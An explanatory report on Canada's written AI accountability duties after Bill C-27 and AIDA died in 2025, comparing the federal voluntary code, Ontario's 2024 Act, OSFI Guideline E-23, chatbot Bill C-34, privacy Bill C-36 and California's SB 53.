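Some witnesses wanted to abandon AIDA. Bianca Wylie of Digital Public, a digital governance firm, urged the committee to remove it from Bill C-27, and Brandusescu wanted the rest of the bill to proceed without it. Quaid and Bengio thought further delay was the greater danger.

The committee began clause-by-clause study in the spring of 2024, starting with the privacy provisions. AIDA was much later in the bill, in clause 39, and the committee does not appear to have reached it. Annex A presented the AIDA amendments as draft committee motions but named no mover. No member appears to have moved them, and the committee appears never to have voted on section 12.

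On 6 January 2025, Governor General Mary Simon prorogued Parliament on the advice of Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, who had announced that he would resign once his party chose a new leader. Bill C-27 was still before the committee and had never reached the Senate, so it died when prorogation ended the session. The House of Commons could have agreed to revive it in a later session, but an election call on 23 March dissolved Parliament the day before it was due to return. The House had never adopted the amendments, so section 12 of the bill still contained the 2022 duty to notify the minister of material harm.

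## Written accountability duties for AI in Canada since January 2025

The Liberals won the April 2025 election under Mark Carney but did not bring AIDA back. Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for artificial intelligence, said in June 2025 that he would put less emphasis on regulating AI and more on its economic benefits. A year later the government introduced two bills narrower than a general AI law, one on online safety that covers AI chatbots and one on privacy.

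Organizations therefore have no federal duty like section 12. Four other instruments resemble it in part:

| | Who has the duty | What they must write | Who can see it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal voluntary code | Signatories that develop or manage general-purpose generative AI | Risk policies and procedures for staff | Nobody has a right to | Operating, not binding |
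| Ontario's 2024 Act | Public bodies that regulations name | Accountability framework | Depends partly on regulations | In force, apparently without AI regulations |
| Guideline E-23 | Federally regulated financial institutions | Model risk framework and inventory of models | The regulator | Takes effect 1 May 2027 |
| Bill C-34 | Operators of large or high-risk chatbot services | User guidelines, digital safety plan and records | The regulator and, in part, the public | In committee |

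### The voluntary code for generative AI

The voluntary code published by ISED (2023) remained in place after Bill C-27 died because it did not depend on the bill. It is for organizations that develop generative AI systems with general-purpose capabilities or manage their operations. Signatories commit to a "comprehensive risk management framework" proportionate to the nature and risks of their activities, including policies, procedures and training to familiarize staff with their duties. This commitment applies to all signatories, even those whose systems are not available to the public. Only developers of publicly available systems also commit to third-party audits before release.

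Section 12, which the same department published two months later, also combined risk policies, staff training and proportionality. The code does not mention a reporting structure or call for a written framework, although a company would almost certainly have to write down some of its staff procedures. The code goes further than section 12 in one respect, because signatories agree to share information with other organizations to avoid gaps in risk management, such as the gap over bias checks between the hypothetical Halifax firm and its retail customer.

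Signatories do not have to show their frameworks to the government or anyone else. Developers of public systems agree to publish other information, such as a description of their training data, but the code has no penalties for those that do not. The 46 signatories include Cohere, IBM and TELUS, but not OpenAI, Google, Meta or Microsoft, which make some of the most widely used systems. In July 2026, OECD's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2026), an entry in an international policy database, still described the code as a voluntary commitment.

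### Ontario's accountability frameworks

Ontario has enacted a duty with the same name as the federal one. Section 5 of the Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2024) requires certain public bodies that use AI, or intend to, to "develop and implement an accountability framework". The word "implement" means that a public body could not comply by writing a framework and then ignoring it, a point that section 12 of the federal proposal left open. The Act does not mention AIDA, and the shared name alone does not show that Ontario copied the federal proposal.

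AIDA would have applied to private business, while Ontario's Act applies to institutions under the province's two freedom-of-information laws, such as ministries and municipalities, and to school boards and children's aid societies. Under the Act, using AI includes using a publicly available tool, so a school board could need a framework for a chatbot it neither built nor bought.

However, section 5 applies only to the public bodies and in the circumstances that regulations specify. The provincial cabinet can also set a framework's form and content by regulation, decide when public bodies must update it, and assign roles to specified individuals. It could require documentation of how a system performs and how staff monitor it. Regulations could therefore require more than section 12 would have, or very little. The explanatory note to the Government of Ontario's *Strengthening Cyber Security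 and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024), the larger statute that contains the Act, describes the frameworks as something that public bodies "may be required" to develop.

The Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025) brought section 5 into force on 29 January 2025, about three weeks after the federal bill died. The province filed its first regulations under the Act on 23 March 2026. They covered cyber security and technology for people under 18 but not AI, according to the law firm Hicks Morley's update, *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026). In September, the OECD's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026) still described the AI provisions as powers to make regulations. The duty is law but does not yet appear to bind any public body.

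Even with regulations, enforcement could be weak. The Act sets no fines, and a public body's failure to comply does not invalidate its decisions. If a school board used AI to allocate places in a program, a parent could not overturn a refusal just because the board had no framework. The Act also does not create a duty of care that would help the parent sue.

The Act does not require public bodies to publish their frameworks. It separately requires them to give the public information about their use of AI, but the details of that duty also depend on regulations. A resident might obtain a framework through a freedom-of-information request, an option AIDA did not give customers of private companies.

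### The bank regulator's guideline

The most detailed of the four instruments is *Guideline E-23* (2025), from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), the federal regulator of banks and insurers. It covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including Canadian branches of foreign banks and insurers. It addresses model risk, the risk of financial, operational or reputational harm to an institution from how it designs or uses a model. The term "model" includes both AI and simpler statistical methods.

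Institutions should document a framework for managing this risk that sets out roles and responsibilities and the processes for identifying, assessing, monitoring and reporting risks. They should also keep an inventory of every model whose risk is more than negligible. Each entry should record the model's owner, developer, reviewer and approver, its data sources, approved uses and limitations, and its next review date.

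If a bank bought the invented résumé tool and judged its risk to be more than negligible, the inventory would show that the tool came from a vendor and who at the bank had approved it. The bank could list a unit as the owner, so the inventory would not always identify one responsible employee. An inspector would still learn more from it than from a general chart of roles, because it links those roles to a particular model.

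The guideline also covers several matters that section 12 omitted. Senior management is responsible for defining roles and ensuring that the board receives reports on model risk. Institutions should review the framework periodically, and a model's reviewers should be independent of its developers. The guideline's data standards cover the data used to develop a model, whereas section 12 referred only to data "used by the system". Section 12 was more specific about training. The guideline calls for staff with the necessary skills but does not ask institutions to describe their training courses and materials.

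The two instruments also have different aims. Section 12 was part of a proposed law about harm to people and biased output. OSFI tells institutions to consider bias and privacy when they use AI, but its definition of model risk concerns damage to the institution. A bank could therefore rate a model as low-risk even if a mistake would seriously affect a customer. The guideline reduces this problem by letting institutions consider effects on customers when they rate models.

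OSFI can see the results of this work, since the inventory is meant to support reporting to the regulator and institutions should be able to show that their governance is sound. Customers have no right to see either document. The guideline sets expectations rather than creating offences, and takes account of an institution's size, complexity and risk profile.

OSFI regulated model risk before AIDA existed. According to the covering letter to its *Guideline E-23*, a 2017 version applied to deposit-taking institutions, and OSFI published a draft revision on 20 November 2023, eight days before Champagne released the text of section 12. The final version takes effect on 1 May 2027. This history gives some support to the Canadian Bankers Association's request for exemptions where AIDA duplicated existing expectations. Under AIDA, a bank would have had to keep an accountability framework for its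 lending system alongside the records OSFI expected, or design one document to satisfy both.

### Chatbots under Bill C-34

The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. Its best-known provision would keep children under 16 off certain social media services, but the bill would also regulate chatbots. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), some of the bill's features resemble those of the Online Harms Act, which the government proposed in 2024 but did not pass. The bill thus derives at least partly from online safety law, and there is no sign that it derives from section 12.

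*Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) defines a chatbot service as a publicly accessible AI system that converses in a human-like way and can simulate a sustained relationship, such as a friendship. The definition depends on what users could do with the system rather than what its maker intended, so it would probably cover general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as companion apps. The duties would apply only to services with a large number of users, as defined by regulation, and to smaller services that the cabinet designated as posing a significant risk of harm. The résumé tool would not qualify because it ranks applicants and does not hold conversations.

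Operators would have a "duty to act responsibly", which would require them to take adequate measures against the risk that a chatbot communicates harmful content, such as content that incites violence, or behaves harmfully, such as by posing as a doctor and giving advice. If a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously injure someone, the service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available. According to DLA Piper, this is almost certainly a response to the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

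This duty would require operators to publish user guidelines describing their measures, provide a way to flag problems, and make a contact person available to users. The guidelines are the only document the duty expressly requires, and they would not cover which employees are responsible for what.

A separate duty to be transparent would produce a much longer document. For each service, the operator would have to submit a digital safety plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission of Canada. The plan would include:

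- the operator's assessment of the risks, its measures against them, how well those measures work and how it judges this;
- any criteria for telling police that a user may kill or seriously injure someone, and the number of times it has done so;
- the resources, including human resources, that it devotes to compliance;
- the number of problems that users flagged and what it did about them;
- a summary of its research into harm from the service;
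- an inventory of the electronic data behind most of this information.

The plan is narrower than section 12's framework in that an operator could describe its human resources by giving the number of staff, without a reporting structure or any account of their training. But the plan would contain evidence of whether the measures worked, which section 12 did not require. Each plan would cover a period set by regulation, so it is closer to the regular reporting Quaid recommended than to section 12's framework.

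Operators would also have to keep all records needed to determine whether they were complying. These might include the role descriptions and training materials that the plan leaves out.

### What the digital safety regulator could demand

The Commission would receive every plan without having to request it. Even without suspecting a breach, inspectors could demand any other document they considered necessary to verify compliance, whether an operator or someone else had it. The Commission could also summon witnesses and compel them to produce documents. It could give accredited research organizations access to the data inventories and order operators to provide data for a particular project.

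Operators would publish a version of the plan on the service. They could leave out trade secrets, confidential business information and the data inventory, and would have to leave out details of reports to police that could prejudice an investigation. Users would still learn far more than under section 12.

The Commission could order an operator to comply if it had reasonable grounds to believe the operator was breaking the law, without the audit and ministerial order that AIDA would have required. An operator that failed to submit a plan could face a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and each further day would count as a new violation. Misleading the Commission would be an offence with a maximum fine of $20 million or 5% of global revenue.

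Much of the bill depends on regulations, as AIDA did. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, law professor Michael Geist (2026) criticized the government for leaving dozens of key issues to regulations, and found implausible one MP's claim that settling everything in the bill would take 1,500 pages. His objection has some force for chatbots, because the bill does not say how many users a service must have before the duties apply. The bill also lists a service's size and its operator's capacity as factors in judging a social media company's measures against harmful content, but has no such list for chatbots. So a small chatbot operator that the cabinet designated would have less assurance of proportionate treatment than AIDA's subsection 12(6) offered.

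The Commission would be a separate body with three to five members appointed by cabinet, whereas AIDA's Commissioner would have been an official within ISED. In November 2026, the advocacy group OpenMedia asked the House of Commons heritage committee to make the Commission more independent and to build protection for users' rights into the safety plans (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*).

The committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, appeared in late November, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The bill was still in committee in early December. If it passes, the cabinet will choose when its provisions take effect, and DLA Piper expected that bringing them into force could take years.

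### The privacy bill

Solomon introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026 to replace the federal privacy law for business. *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform* (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, 2026) described it as part of carrying out the government's national AI strategy, *AI for All*. The bill would create rights concerning automated decisions and fines of up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue, according to *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (Parliament Audit, 2026).

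The existing law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, requires businesses to adopt privacy policies and practices, train their staff in them and designate someone to be accountable. The privacy part of Bill C-27 would have turned this into a "privacy management program". The Privacy Commissioner could have asked to see a company's program and recommended corrections, much as the AI Commissioner could have done with an accountability framework.

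If Bill C-36 carries that program over, many companies that use AI will have a written duty resembling the one in section 12, but only for personal information. The Halifax firm's program would cover how it collects and protects applicants' résumés, but not necessarily who tests the résumé tool's rankings for bias or who can stop the tool when the rankings are wrong.

The government also plans to change who enforces privacy law. Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* (2026) described a single powerful regulator for online safety and privacy, and Parliament Audit noted that the independent privacy watchdog would not enforce the new Act. The bill is not in force, and Parliament Audit cited Geist's estimate that it would take effect in about 2030.

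### California's published frameworks

California already requires some AI companies to publish their frameworks. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but only those with annual revenues above US$500 million must write, follow and publish a framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon, and describe the internal governance that ensures the company carries it out. Companies must review it at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days, although they may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to US$1 million per violation. Anyone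 in Canada can read these frameworks online, unlike those that section 12 would have required. But SB 53 applies to only a few very large developers and would not cover the firm that sells the résumé tool or the retailer that uses it.
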